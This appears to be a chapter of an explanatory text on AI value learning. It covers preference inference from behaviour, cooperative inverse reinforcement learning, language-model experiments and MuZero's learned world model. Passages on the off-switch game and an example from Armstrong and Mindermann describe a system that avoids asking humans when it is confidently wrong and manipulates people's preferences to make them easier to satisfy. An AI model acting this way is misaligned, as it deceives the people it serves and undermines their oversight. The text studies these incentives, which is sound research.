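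Some of the simplest explanations are also absurd. In one, the owner wants nothing, and the planner just lists what the owner does. In another, the owner wants only to do exactly what they do, and succeeds perfectly. Neither needs to be much longer than a description of the behaviour, which every explanation has to include anyway. A sensible explanation must also specify which actions were mistakes, and how bad they were. For example, seeing irrelevant numbers changes how much people will pay for things, and seems to do so more for chocolate than for wine, so a full explanation would have to include the size of each effect. Armstrong and Mindermann give only informal arguments that sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones, and they call this claim a conjecture. But the sign reversal is enough to show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't work. That argument assumes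 only that the programming language is reasonable, since a contrived one could make any chosen explanation short.

It does help to add an assumption about people that doesn't come from observing them. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Such assumptions concern which reward functions are plausible and what counts as roughly rational. The obvious one is that $\beta$ is positive, meaning that people tend to choose what is better for them. This rules out the interpretation that the owner hates the letter and keeps it anyway.

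Even this assumption is sometimes false. Sotala describes a test called "Less Is More", in which a child points at a tray with five treats or a tray with two and receives the treats on the *other* tray. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats even though they understand the rule. Here they behave as if $\beta$ were negative, and a robot that assumed otherwise would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

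Systematic mistakes can mislead the robot even when $\beta$ is positive overall, because the noisy formula treats each one as a separate accident. Suppose an owner treasures their father's letters but has a habit of throwing out piles of post unsorted, and loses three of the letters this way. With the same utilities as before and $\beta = 1$, the robot's probability that the owner treasures the letters falls from 50 per cent to 0.43 per cent, because it counts one habit as three considered decisions. Researchers have built models of particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred them together with the person's preferences, but each model covers only the biases that somebody thought to include.

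Another approach is to examine how the person decides. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a strong hand. She may want his money and have concluded from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confident manner that he has the better hand. For this hand, the two aims are exact opposites but lead to the same action. Her reasoning would reveal which aim she has, since she relies on the cards in one case and Bob's manner in the other. But an observer would have to know which parts of Alice's brain represent the cards and which represent Bob, and this is a version of the pointing problem.

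People constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share some normative assumptions. Human text is full of such judgements, so a language model could plausibly learn the assumptions from it. The theorem still applies, because writing is behaviour too, and trusting what people write about each other's motives is itself a normative assumption. But that assumption seems much easier to accept than a hand-made catalogue of human biases.

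*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence that language models interpret choices as people do. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step to infer people's preferences from their choices, its inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with those of human participants. But it was much worse at predicting which gambles people would take. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the option of highest expected value, compared with 0.48 for people's real choices. Its predictions were closer to people's real choices when it was asked what monkeys would choose.

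Liu and colleagues point out that people also overestimate each other's rationality when they interpret behaviour. The models, all from 2024, seem to have learned this shared assumption along with the useful ones. A robot that interpreted the owner this way might well mistake their carelessness with the post for indifference, though it probably wouldn't think that they hated the letter.

### Values that people never get to show

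Behaviour reveals only a small part of what someone cares about, even to a perfect interpreter. De Font-Reaulx, for example, values not having a scorpion in the bedroom but has never had occasion to show it. Predicting how people would value outcomes about which they have revealed nothing is called the value generalization problem. The problem gets worse as systems become more capable. A music player only has to predict which songs somebody likes, but a system that can change the world in new ways has to predict what people would think of changes that have never happened. Statistics from other people help predict taste in songs but help little with outcomes that have no precedent.

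De Font-Reaulx replies that many values exist for the sake of others, so a system can infer them from one another. Few people have met the cousin of the French president, but anyone can predict that this cousin does not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because the cousin presumably wants to stay healthy. De Font-Reaulx writes the value of an outcome $o$ as

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \mathrm{Impact}(o, x_i),$$

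where $r(o)$ is the value of $o$ for its own sake, and each impact is the difference that $o$ makes to the expected value of some other outcome $x_i$.

Suppose the robot is considering putting a humidifier beside the letter, and the owner has never expressed an opinion about humidifiers. The owner believes that the damp would lower the letter's chance of surviving the year from 99 to 79 per cent, and that a surviving letter is worth 2 and a ruined one 0. The impact of putting the humidifier there is $2 \times 0.79 - 2 \times 0.99 = -0.4$, so the robot should put it somewhere else.

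The same reasoning works in the other direction. If Miriam gets a flu vaccine, an observer can infer that she values being vaccinated, and from this infer that she values not having the flu. An observer using standard inverse reinforcement learning might stop at the first step and conclude that Miriam finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself.

Sotala had earlier made a related complaint about utility functions, which rank outcomes but don't record the reasons for the ranking. American law once gave landowners unlimited control of the air above their land. When the aeroplane arrived, a ranking of older outcomes could not settle whether landowners should be able to forbid flights. Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala suggests the decision seems sensible because it did landowners little harm and made a new kind of travel possible. A system could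 reach that judgement only if it knew why people wanted control of their land.

De Font-Reaulx's reply seems right for outcomes that matter because of their effects, and these include most catastrophes. It works less well for $r(o)$, the values that people hold for their own sake, because nothing further explains them. It may also be unclear which of these values explains a person's other values. Keeping the letter, for example, fits two explanations. The owner may treasure it because their father wrote it, in which case his old wristwatch probably matters too, or they may treasure it for a story it tells about their childhood, in which case a photocopy might do and the watch might not matter.

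Inferring what someone wants also requires choosing whose beliefs to use. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI system should help someone smoke if they smoke only because they wrongly think it is harmless. The system could calculate what the smoker wants given their current beliefs, or what they would want if they knew smoking was harmful. More evidence about the smoker might make both answers more precise, but it would not show which one the system should act on.

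### Teaching and asking

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object that the usual method, in which the robot only watches, assumes that people act as though no robot were there. Someone who makes coffee efficiently doesn't teach the robot well. A good teacher would explain the steps and show the robot where the spare coffee is, and the robot would ask what the buttons do. The paper instead models the problem as a game in which the human and the robot both receive the human's reward, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn.

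In their office supplies example, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1 - \theta$, and only the human knows $\theta$. The human makes two items while the robot watches, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If $\theta = 0.49$, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so a human who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would take this as a preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth $90 \times 0.51 = 45.9$. If the human makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Teaching the robot this way gives a higher total value whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

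Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a navigation task with 500 reward functions, and the robot did better after demonstrations designed to teach than after ones designed only to earn reward. It learned best when it assumed a moderate amount of noise in the human's behaviour. Solving such games exactly takes a lot of computation. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced that computation by an exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the human is rational. In the larger problems they could then solve, the human still taught and the robot still interpreted the human's actions as teaching.

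People also teach by talking, and a system can infer their values from a remark as it would from any other action. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) applies this to a flight-booking assistant, which updates its estimate of a traveller's preferences after each request and uses that estimate to choose later flights without instructions. Words can be much more informative than actions. "My father wrote that" explains why someone keeps a book, which watching years of clear-outs might not reveal. But the system then needs a model of why people say things. Someone might praise kale salad to sound healthy, for example, which is a rational choice of words but weak evidence that they enjoy it.

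The robot also has to decide whether to ask. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse a robot that can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let a human stop it. Let $U$ be the plan's value to the human, which the robot doesn't know for certain, and let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the human allows a plan with that value. Switching off is worth 0. The advantage of proposing the plan over the robot's best alternative is

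$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}.$$

A perfectly rational human allows good plans and stops bad ones. In that case $\Delta$ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad, because the human's decision gives the robot information it lacks.

Asking is worth less when the human can make mistakes. In the earlier example, a sheet of paper has one chance in ten of being precious. Binning it is worth 1 if it is worthless and −100 if it is precious, and asking subtracts 0.5. Asking was worth 0.4 on average when the owner always answered correctly. An owner who follows the noisy formula with $\beta = 1$ would let the robot bin a worthless sheet only 73 per cent of the time, so asking would be worth $0.9 \times 0.73 - 0.5 \approx 0.16$. This is still better than leaving the sheet alone, which is worth 0. But if the owner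 answered at random, asking would be worth about −5.

If the robot is certain of $U$, it has no reason to ask anyone who might make a mistake. This is sometimes right. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery should not offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the human communicates preferences to the robot. When the human is only partly rational, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

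But a robot can easily be certain and wrong. The robot that saw three letters go out with the post put the chance that the owner treasures them at 0.43 per cent. If it uses this figure for the next letter, binning it without asking is worth $0.9957 - 0.43 \approx 0.57$, while asking an owner who never makes mistakes is worth only about 0.50. So the robot doesn't ask, although one question would have corrected it. The safety that comes from uncertainty depends on the robot having a reasonable model of the owner's mistakes.

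It also depends on the robot not influencing the evidence. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the product, and concludes that they like it. In their formal model, a system that assigns even a small probability to the manipulated preferences being real may expect to gain by replacing people's preferences with ones that are easier to satisfy. If people are not fully rational, the system can gain by taking over their choices even when it has their preferences right.

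### How well language models infer preferences and goals

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models learn about a person from their choices. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights to a simulated traveller and then found out which one the traveller preferred. The flights differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. There were 624 possible travellers. After each round, the researchers tested the model on new sets of flights, where random guessing would be right a third of the time.

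Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* tested how well models could infer travellers' flight preferences over several rounds. Gemini 1.5 Pro was right 45 per cent of the time after one round and 51 per cent after five. GPT-4.1 Mini improved only from 40 to 42 per cent, and two of the smaller models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, didn't improve at all. A program that applied Bayes' rule exactly went from 58 to 81 per cent. Human participants, tested on some of the same travellers, went from 39 to 47 per cent, so the larger models were not unusually bad by human standards. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor extending the task from five rounds to 30 helped the models much. According to the paper, they often used simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

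Qiu and colleagues then trained smaller models to imitate the Bayesian program, including its wrong guesses. Gemma 2 9B, which had stayed at 37 per cent, now went from 57 to 76 per cent. Training on the correct answers took it only to 61 per cent, probably because nobody could have inferred the correct answer in an early round, while the Bayesian guess reflects the evidence so far. The models also applied what they had learned to recommending hotels and shopping for real products, so the original failure looks more like a lack of suitable training than a fixed limit.

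Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined the internals of the same Gemma models. The version trained on Bayesian guesses made the ideal recommendation 84 per cent of the time and the version trained on correct answers 69 per cent, while the original was close to chance. Linear probes could read estimates of the traveller's preferences from the middle layers of both trained versions, but more accurately from the Bayesian-trained one. The version trained on correct answers encoded more information about the traveller than it used in its recommendations. Giving it the Bayesian-trained version's internal beliefs improved its recommendations, but not to that version's level, so part of its difficulty was in acting on what it had inferred.

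The flight task leaves out the hardest part of the problem. The simulated travellers always choose the flight they like best, so a model never has to decide whether a choice was a mistake. The task also lists the four features that can matter.

Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, tested how well language models infer goals from longer sequences of actions. They used planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks or moving packages by truck, and gave each model a list of possible goals and some of the actions an agent had taken. They compared the models with a conventional program that works out which actions each goal requires and counts how many have appeared. The table shows how often the true goal was among those ranked first.

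| Share of actions seen | Conventional program | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.8% | 67.3% | 47.3% | 44.3% |
| 50% | 69.0% | 76.7% | 45.5% | 36.4% |
| 100% | 98.8% | 96.9% | 78.5% | 44.8% |

Hedging explains part of GPT-OSS-20B's early lead. When shown a tenth of the actions, it ranked an average of about five goals joint first, compared with 1.3 for the conventional program. When shown all the actions, GPT-OSS-20B usually named just one goal and was nearly always right. GPT-4o did no better with the whole sequence than with a tenth of it, which suggests that it relied on prior expectations about which goals were likely. GPT-5.4 did use the evidence, but it scored only 53.6 per cent on the hardest puzzles, which involve robots in a dockyard, even when shown every action. The prompt asked for scores before any explanation, so the test may underestimate what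 GPT-5.4 could do with more reasoning, and stronger models have appeared since. Still, the success of a 20-billion-parameter model shows that inferring goals this way does not require a very large one.

### What the system needs to know about people

In most of these experiments, the researchers supply the possible goals and the options the person had, but in a real flat nobody does. Language models can help to supply them. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* uses a language model to suggest the alternatives an observer would have in mind, then uses those alternatives to interpret the action. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) studies robots that help people cook, and compares methods that know the 30 possible recipes with methods that must consider any goal a person could put into words. Having a language model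 propose explanations and another method weigh them makes sense if language models are better at the first task than the second, as the flight results suggest.

The world model has to represent the owner as well as the letter, including what the owner could have done, what they expected to happen and what they didn't know. Even a model that predicts perfectly that the letter will be pulped will get the owner's wishes wrong if it cannot represent that they thought the grey box was for storage.

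The assumptions about people have to come from somewhere else. A designer can build in a crude one, such as a positive $\beta$, or a system can learn subtler ones from what people write about each other. The subtler ones are probably better, but they include people's shared errors. The system cannot find out which assumptions are wrong just by watching its owner for longer.

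## How MuZero plans, and what its learned model leaves out

A robot that has learned its owner's values still needs a planner to act on them. MuZero, a game-playing system from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, is a clear example of a planner that searches inside a learned world model. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020), in *MuZero*, describe the system as a successor to AlphaGo, the first program to defeat humans at Go, and AlphaZero, which taught itself Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

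AlphaZero's designers supplied the rules of each game, which its search used to work out the position after each imagined move, list the legal moves and tell when a game was over. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the rules in this search with a model that learns from play. Their system, MuZero, gets a list of legal moves only for the real position.

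### From observation to action

MuZero's model consists of three functions, all of them neural networks that train together. The representation function $h$ compresses recent observations into a latent state, a list of numbers that summarises the situation:

$$s^0 = h(o_1, \dots, o_t)$$

In an Atari video game, the input is the last 32 screens and the last 32 actions. The dynamics function $g$ does the job of a world model. It takes a latent state and an imagined action, and predicts the reward and the next latent state:

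$$r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k)$$

The prediction function $f$ reads a latent state and outputs a policy, which is a probability for each action, and a value, in the reinforcement-learning sense of expected future reward:

$$p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$$

MuZero uses these functions in Monte Carlo tree search, which avoids trying most of the possible sequences of actions. An Atari game has up to 18 actions at each step, so it can have nearly 1.9 million five-step sequences. The search builds a tree of imagined futures one branch at a time and uses most of its simulations on the branches that look best so far. MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari.

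Each simulation starts from the present latent state and works its way down the tree. In each state $s$ it takes the action $a$ with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(a) = Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average return from earlier simulations that took this action, $N(s,a)$ is the number of those simulations, and $N(s)$ is the number that took any action from this state. $P(s,a)$, the policy prior, is the probability $f$ assigned to the action. The second term favours actions with a high prior and few visits. Schrittwieser and colleagues set the weight $c$ to $1.25 + \log(1 + (N(s)+1)/19{,}652)$, which stays close to 1.25 even after 800 simulations.

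When a simulation reaches an action it hasn't tried, $g$ predicts the reward and the next latent state, and $f$ predicts that state's policy and value. The search then goes back up the path and updates the averages. For the first action on a path of $l$ steps, the return is

$$G = r^1 + \gamma r^2 + \dots + \gamma^{l-1} r^l + \gamma^l v^l.$$

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for getting a box to the far side of a room, with $\gamma = 0.9$. It can set off straight across the room or along the wall, and its policy prior gives these 0.6 and 0.4. The table shows five simulations. (MuZero also rescales $Q$ to lie between 0 and 1, which isn't needed here.)

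| Simulation | Score, straight across | Score, along the wall | What the robot imagines | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Straight across; the new state has value 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.50 | Straight across, then a table in the way; value 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.71 | Along the wall; value 0.4 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.79 | Along the wall, then delivery; reward 1 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.96 | The same route, with nothing more to earn afterwards | 0.90 |

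All the scores are zero at first, and MuZero breaks the tie by choosing the action with the higher prior. In the second simulation, the robot looks a move further and finds the table, which lowers the average return for going straight across from 0.45 to 0.27. The score for the wall is then $0 + 0.4 \times \sqrt{2} \times 1.25 \approx 0.71$, higher than the 0.62 for going straight across, so the robot tries the wall in the third simulation. In the fourth, it looks one move further along that route and finds the reward.

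MuZero chooses its real action according to the visit counts. Three of the five simulations went along the wall, so if MuZero samples in proportion to visits, it takes that route with probability 0.6, up from 0.4 under the prior.

### Training and results

MuZero plays games using this search and stores what happened. To train the networks, it takes a stored position, runs the model forward $K = 5$ steps using the actions it really took, and compares the predictions with the record:

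$$\text{loss} = \sum_{k=0}^{K}\left[\,\ell_r(r^k, u^k) + \ell_v(v^k, z^k) + \ell_p(p^k, \pi^k)\right] + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The first term compares the predicted reward with the real reward $u$. The second compares the predicted value with $z$, which is the final result in board games and, in Atari, the reward over the next few steps plus the search's estimate of the reward after them. The third term compares the predicted policy with $\pi$, the policy the search produced. The last term discourages large network weights, $w$. In the box example, training would move the prior from 0.6 and 0.4 towards 0.4 and 0.6, and the next search would start from this better guess.

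The dynamics function $g$ never receives a correct next latent state to copy. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026), a theoretical study of this kind of learning, calls it implicit. The function improves only because better latent states lead to better predictions of reward, value and policy.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041 per cent of a human tester's, compared with 1,920 per cent for R2D2, the best earlier system, which had no world model. MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 of the 57 games. In Go, its learned model worked well in much longer searches than those used in training. When Schrittwieser and colleagues raised the search time from about 0.1 seconds a move to 10, MuZero still played as well as AlphaZero, which searched with the true rules. In Atari, performance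 levelled off at around 100 simulations.

### The broken vase

MuZero is trained to predict only reward, value and policy. Unlike a network that predicts text or video, it has no loss term for predicting what it sees, so its latent state only needs to support those three predictions. Schrittwieser and colleagues present this as an advantage because the agent can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate ..." without using capacity on irrelevant detail.

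Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave this idea a definition. For a policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, the Bellman operator computes the expected reward of the next step plus the discounted $v$ of the state that follows:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\right]$$

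Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if this calculation gives the same results in both, however much the models differ otherwise.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that earns reward only for moving a box and knocks over a vase of water in its path. Suppose the room with the box also has a vase near the wall, and the robot's best route breaks it. With the box in the same place, every future reward is the same whether the vase is whole or broken, and so are the value and the best policy. The loss therefore doesn't rise if $h$ gives both versions of the room the same latent state.

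Later the owner, who is fond of the vase, has an engineer add an evaluator that scores latent states by what the owner cares about. A whole vase should score 10 and a broken one 0. But, as with the letter and the pizza menu, the evaluator has to give both the same score. If whole and broken vases are equally common in its training data, scoring both 5 gives the smallest squared error. The route that breaks the vase and the one that spares it then get the same score from the evaluator, so the planner takes the quicker one. The planner is working properly, and the evaluator is working as well as its input allows.

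*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version. It considers the class of models that get the value function of every policy right. If some feature of the state never affects value, a model in this class may assign that feature any dynamics. For example, if a vase's condition never affects value, broken vases could mend themselves overnight in the model. Planning with such a model still produces the best possible policy for the original reward. The paper also shows that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's loss pushes its model towards this class.

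The theorem allows MuZero to lose information about the vase but doesn't imply that it will. The two rooms look different on camera, and the latent state may happen to keep some of that difference, because no term in the loss removes it. Anyone who wanted to add an evaluator later would have to check whether the information is still there.

A toy experiment in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows what can happen when a representation leaves out information that a later task needs. An agent learned to open a combination lock with three dials and 125 possible settings. Only the left and middle dials affected reward, so a representation built to predict reward could reduce the 125 settings to 25 by ignoring the right dial. This made learning faster on a second lock that also ignored the right dial. On a third lock, where the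 right dial mattered, the agent could not reuse the representation without changing it. The owner's new evaluator has the same problem when it needs information that the learned model left out.

### How much survives in practice

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained a decoder to see what MuZero's latent states contain. The decoder is a network that turns each latent state back into a picture of the game. They did this for two board games, 9×9 Go and Gomoku, and for the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. The decoder recovered the stones in the board games well. In the Atari games it recovered outlines but blurred or lost small moving objects, including the ball in Breakout.

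The pictures got worse as the model predicted further ahead. Board positions remained recognisable after long predicted sequences, but Atari scenes increasingly differed from the real ones beyond about five steps, which is as far ahead as the model predicts in training.

These pictures probably overstate how much visual detail an ordinary MuZero keeps. The decoder was trained together with the rest of the system, which encouraged the latent states to keep detail that the standard loss would let them drop. But something missing from the pictures may still be in the latent state. An agent that plays Breakout well must have some information about the ball, yet the ball covers so few pixels that leaving it out barely increases the decoder's error. The decoder could also leave out a small object that matters a great deal to its owner.

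Adding the decoder made little overall difference to how well MuZero played. With it, MuZero was slightly stronger in the board games, better in Ms. Pacman and slightly worse in Breakout and Pong. So for these games, keeping a full picture of the scene does little to increase reward, though developers can train the model to keep one with little loss in performance. Later variants of MuZero add a self-supervised loss, partly to make the latent states more accurate.

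Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, argues that a latent state should keep what its task requires and drop what gets in the way, so keeping more information doesn't by itself make it better. Kim distinguishes states that suffice for prediction from states that suffice for control, and places MuZero near the selective end of a scale that starts with models that reproduce every pixel. This standard seems right for a system with one fixed task. But a value learner has to build its model before it knows everything the owner cares about, so information that is useless for today's reward may be what the evaluator needs after the next conversation with the owner.

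The 2020 paper by Grimm and colleagues contains a partial remedy. As developers add policies and functions that a model must get right, the set of acceptable models shrinks, until only a perfect model of the environment is left. Identifying that perfect model takes as many independent functions as there are states, which is infeasible for a real flat. But a model that is right about several functions is also right about every weighted sum of them. If one function tracks the box and another tracks the vase, the model supports any trade-off between the two.

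Developers would therefore need a list of the things people might care about, but not how much the owner cares about the vase. Such a list is closer to what Wentworth calls the inputs to human values. Standard MuZero's list has only one entry, the reward signal it trains on.

Chance events cause a further difficulty because MuZero's dynamics function predicts a single next state, even when more than one is possible. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues prove in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) that such a model can still predict expected value correctly one step ahead. But if the box gets through a gap half the time and jams half the time, MuZero may represent both outcomes as one state of intermediate value, and an evaluator added later could not inspect them separately.

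Letting the model predict random outcomes doesn't solve this, because MuZero's loss is lower for the wrong model. Suppose getting through is worth 1, jamming is worth 0, and the two are equally likely. A model that correctly predicts each outcome half the time will fail to match the real outcome half the time, so its average squared error is 0.5. A model that always predicts a state worth 0.5 has an error of only 0.25. Voelcker and colleagues correct the loss by subtracting the part of the error that comes from the model's own randomness, but the value function then needs a separate loss.

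### Plans the system has never tried

A robot that learns something new about its owner may need a plan unlike anything it has done before. MuZero's model seems least reliable for such plans. For *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft and 20 to play Breakout. In each task the same action in the same state always had the same result, so randomness could not explain any errors in the model's predictions. They compared the reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward those actions earned.

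The predictions for the agents' usual behaviour were nearly perfect about one step ahead and got steadily worse over longer stretches, up to ten steps in the first two tasks and five in Breakout. This shows that the model is not truly value equivalent, since it gets values wrong even for the policy that produced its training data. He et al. then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in the pole task and of four in the others. The model's error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take.

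They also used models from early in training to evaluate the better policies that the same agents learned later. The errors were large in the pole and spacecraft tasks. If a better policy doesn't score higher under the model, searching the model more deeply won't help find that policy. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for the policies to earn noticeably different rewards.

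To see how this affects planning, He and colleagues replaced the policy prior with equal probabilities for every action, so that it would not guide the search. They also removed the value network's estimates to isolate the model's contribution. This unguided search worked with the true rules. With the learned model, it worked to some degree for the pole but failed completely for the spacecraft and Breakout. When they restored the prior, planning did better than the prior alone on the pole and spacecraft tasks, but not in Breakout.

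He and colleagues conclude that the prior both speeds up the search and keeps it among familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. This is sensible in a game whose reward never changes, but a prior learned from an old reward can steer the search away from actions that a new evaluator would rate highly. Suppose the prior gives some action a probability of 0.001, because the robot has never had a reason to take it. Over 50 simulations, the exploration term for this action rises to at most about $0.001 \times \sqrt{50} \times 1.25 \approx 0.009$. Values run from 0 to 1, so the search will not try the action unless it estimates the value of every other action to be close to 0. A low prior alone could therefore keep the robot from considering the careful route around the vase, even with a perfect evaluator.

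### What the planning is for

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) tested how much MuZero's performance depends on planning ahead before each move in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*. They trained versions of MuZero that used search for only some purposes, on eight tasks that included Ms. Pacman, 9×9 Go, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and three that involved controlling a simulated body. The table gives the median results, on a scale where an untrained network scores 0 and the full system scores 100.

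| Where the agent uses tree search | Score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere; it learns from one step of lookahead | 46.7 |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7 |
| Computing what the policy should learn | 68.5 |
| Both of these | 90.3 |
| Both of these, and choosing actions after training | 100 |

Search helps mostly during training, when it finds better actions, the policy network learns to imitate them, and the agent gathers more useful experience. In a separate comparison, switching search off after training lowered performance by only 7.4 points, but Go and Acrobot, one of the control tasks, depended heavily on it at test time. He and colleagues also found that planning helped substantially in their three tasks throughout training. But in Atari, Schrittwieser and colleagues had found that MuZero played well when it ran a single simulation, which leaves the policy network alone to choose the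 move.

In most of the tasks, the depth of the search tree also made little difference to what the policy learned. Looking two steps ahead was enough for reasonable performance even in Go and Sokoban.

Planning also helped little in new situations. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a small version of Pacman, then tested them on mazes they had not seen. More search with the learned model improved performance very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which performance dropped sharply. Replacing the model with a perfect simulator helped somewhat more, but the agents still did much worse than agents trained directly on the new mazes.

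The value network was a source of error as well as the model. When the researchers replaced Monte Carlo tree search with a breadth-first search, which examines every action at each level of the tree before going deeper, performance collapsed even with a perfect simulator. They suggest that the value network is inaccurate for states that the policy would rarely reach. Breadth-first search visits many of these states, which Monte Carlo tree search avoids by following the prior.

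For a value learner, this means that giving a trained MuZero a new evaluator would probably change its behaviour less than the diagram of its parts suggests, because the policy prior, the value network and the distinctions made by the latent states would still reflect the old reward. Neither study changed the reward after training, so this is an inference from how the parts behave with the original reward. Continued training on the new reward would presumably remove the old reward's influence over time.

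### MuZero on the six parts

Of the six parts a value learner needs, MuZero's strongest is its planner, which plays Go better the longer it searches. MuZero also has a built-in link from scores to behaviour. It chooses actions using the visit counts, which depend on the scores, so no other routine can control its behaviour while the scores go unused. But the policy prior weakens this link because it influences the counts directly and may reflect an older set of scores.

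The evaluator is a more awkward case. MuZero has a place for one, since $g$ predicts reward and $f$ predicts value, and developers could train both on a measure of what people care about. If they did so from the start, and breaking a vase lowered the reward, the latent state would have to distinguish whole vases from broken ones, at least where the difference affected the robot's predictions. But somebody would first have to build the system that computes that reward from the camera image. The recogniser of happy faces that Soares warns about could fill this role as easily as a good measure of human values.

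MuZero has no component that infers values from evidence. It receives its reward as a number and has no reason to model why the number is what it is. If a person winces as the vase falls, the wince is just part of the image, and $h$ can discard it unless it helps predict reward.

How useful MuZero's world model would be for value learning therefore depends on its reward. In Pong, very little affects reward, so the model needs to represent very little. An agent whose reward depended on people and their belongings would have to represent much more, but it would still represent a keepsake only to the extent that keepsakes affected its reward.

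Retraining could revise what MuZero values even if its latent states have lost the vase, because MuZero keeps the original observations. In Atari it keeps the latest 125,000 sequences of 200 frames. MuZero Reanalyze, a variant, already reruns its search on old games to produce fresh training targets. Developers could recompute the rewards in those games by a corrected standard and retrain the networks. Training would then push $h$ to encode vases. But someone outside the system would first have to discover that the reward was wrong. MuZero treats reward as the thing to predict and maximise, so nothing it observes can count as evidence against it.

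## Planners built on self-supervised world models

An obvious way to keep MuZero's model from losing information about the vase is to also train it to predict future observations. Some researchers have added a loss for this to MuZero. Others first train a self-supervised world model, then attach a policy or planner to it.

### What a predictive loss adds to MuZero

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, built a version of MuZero called EfficientZero. Once the agent has acted, it sees the next screen, and the representation function $h$ turns that screen into a latent state. EfficientZero trains the dynamics function $g$ to match this state, which the original MuZero doesn't do:

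$$\ell_{\text{consistency}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{5} \cos\left(\hat{s}_{t+k},\, s_{t+k}\right)$$

$\hat{s}_{t+k}$ is the latent state that $g$ predicts $k$ steps ahead, $s_{t+k}$ is the latent state that $h$ computes from the real screen, and the cosine measures how closely these two lists of numbers point in the same direction. EfficientZero passes both states through small extra networks before comparing them. Each comparison covers at least a few hundred numbers, whereas a reward is a single number.

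Ye and colleagues tested EfficientZero on 26 Atari games after about two hours of play on each, with scores scaled so that random play gets 0 and a human tester gets 1. Its mean score was 1.943 and its median 1.090. Without the consistency loss, these fell to 0.881 and 0.340. Removing either of their other two changes to MuZero caused a smaller drop.

They also froze the trained networks and trained a decoder to reconstruct images from latent states. The decoder reconstructed the current screen well with or without the consistency loss, but the predicted screens were recognisable only with it. A planner's evaluator has to read predicted states. Without the loss, the vase could be present in the latent state for the current room but missing from the one predicted a few steps later.

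However, a consistency loss doesn't force $h$ to keep information about the vase. If $h$ gave every screen the same latent state, $g$ could predict it perfectly. EfficientZero discourages this total collapse by treating the real state as a fixed target in each update and by training on reward prediction. But an $h$ that leaves out only the vase can also have a very low loss.

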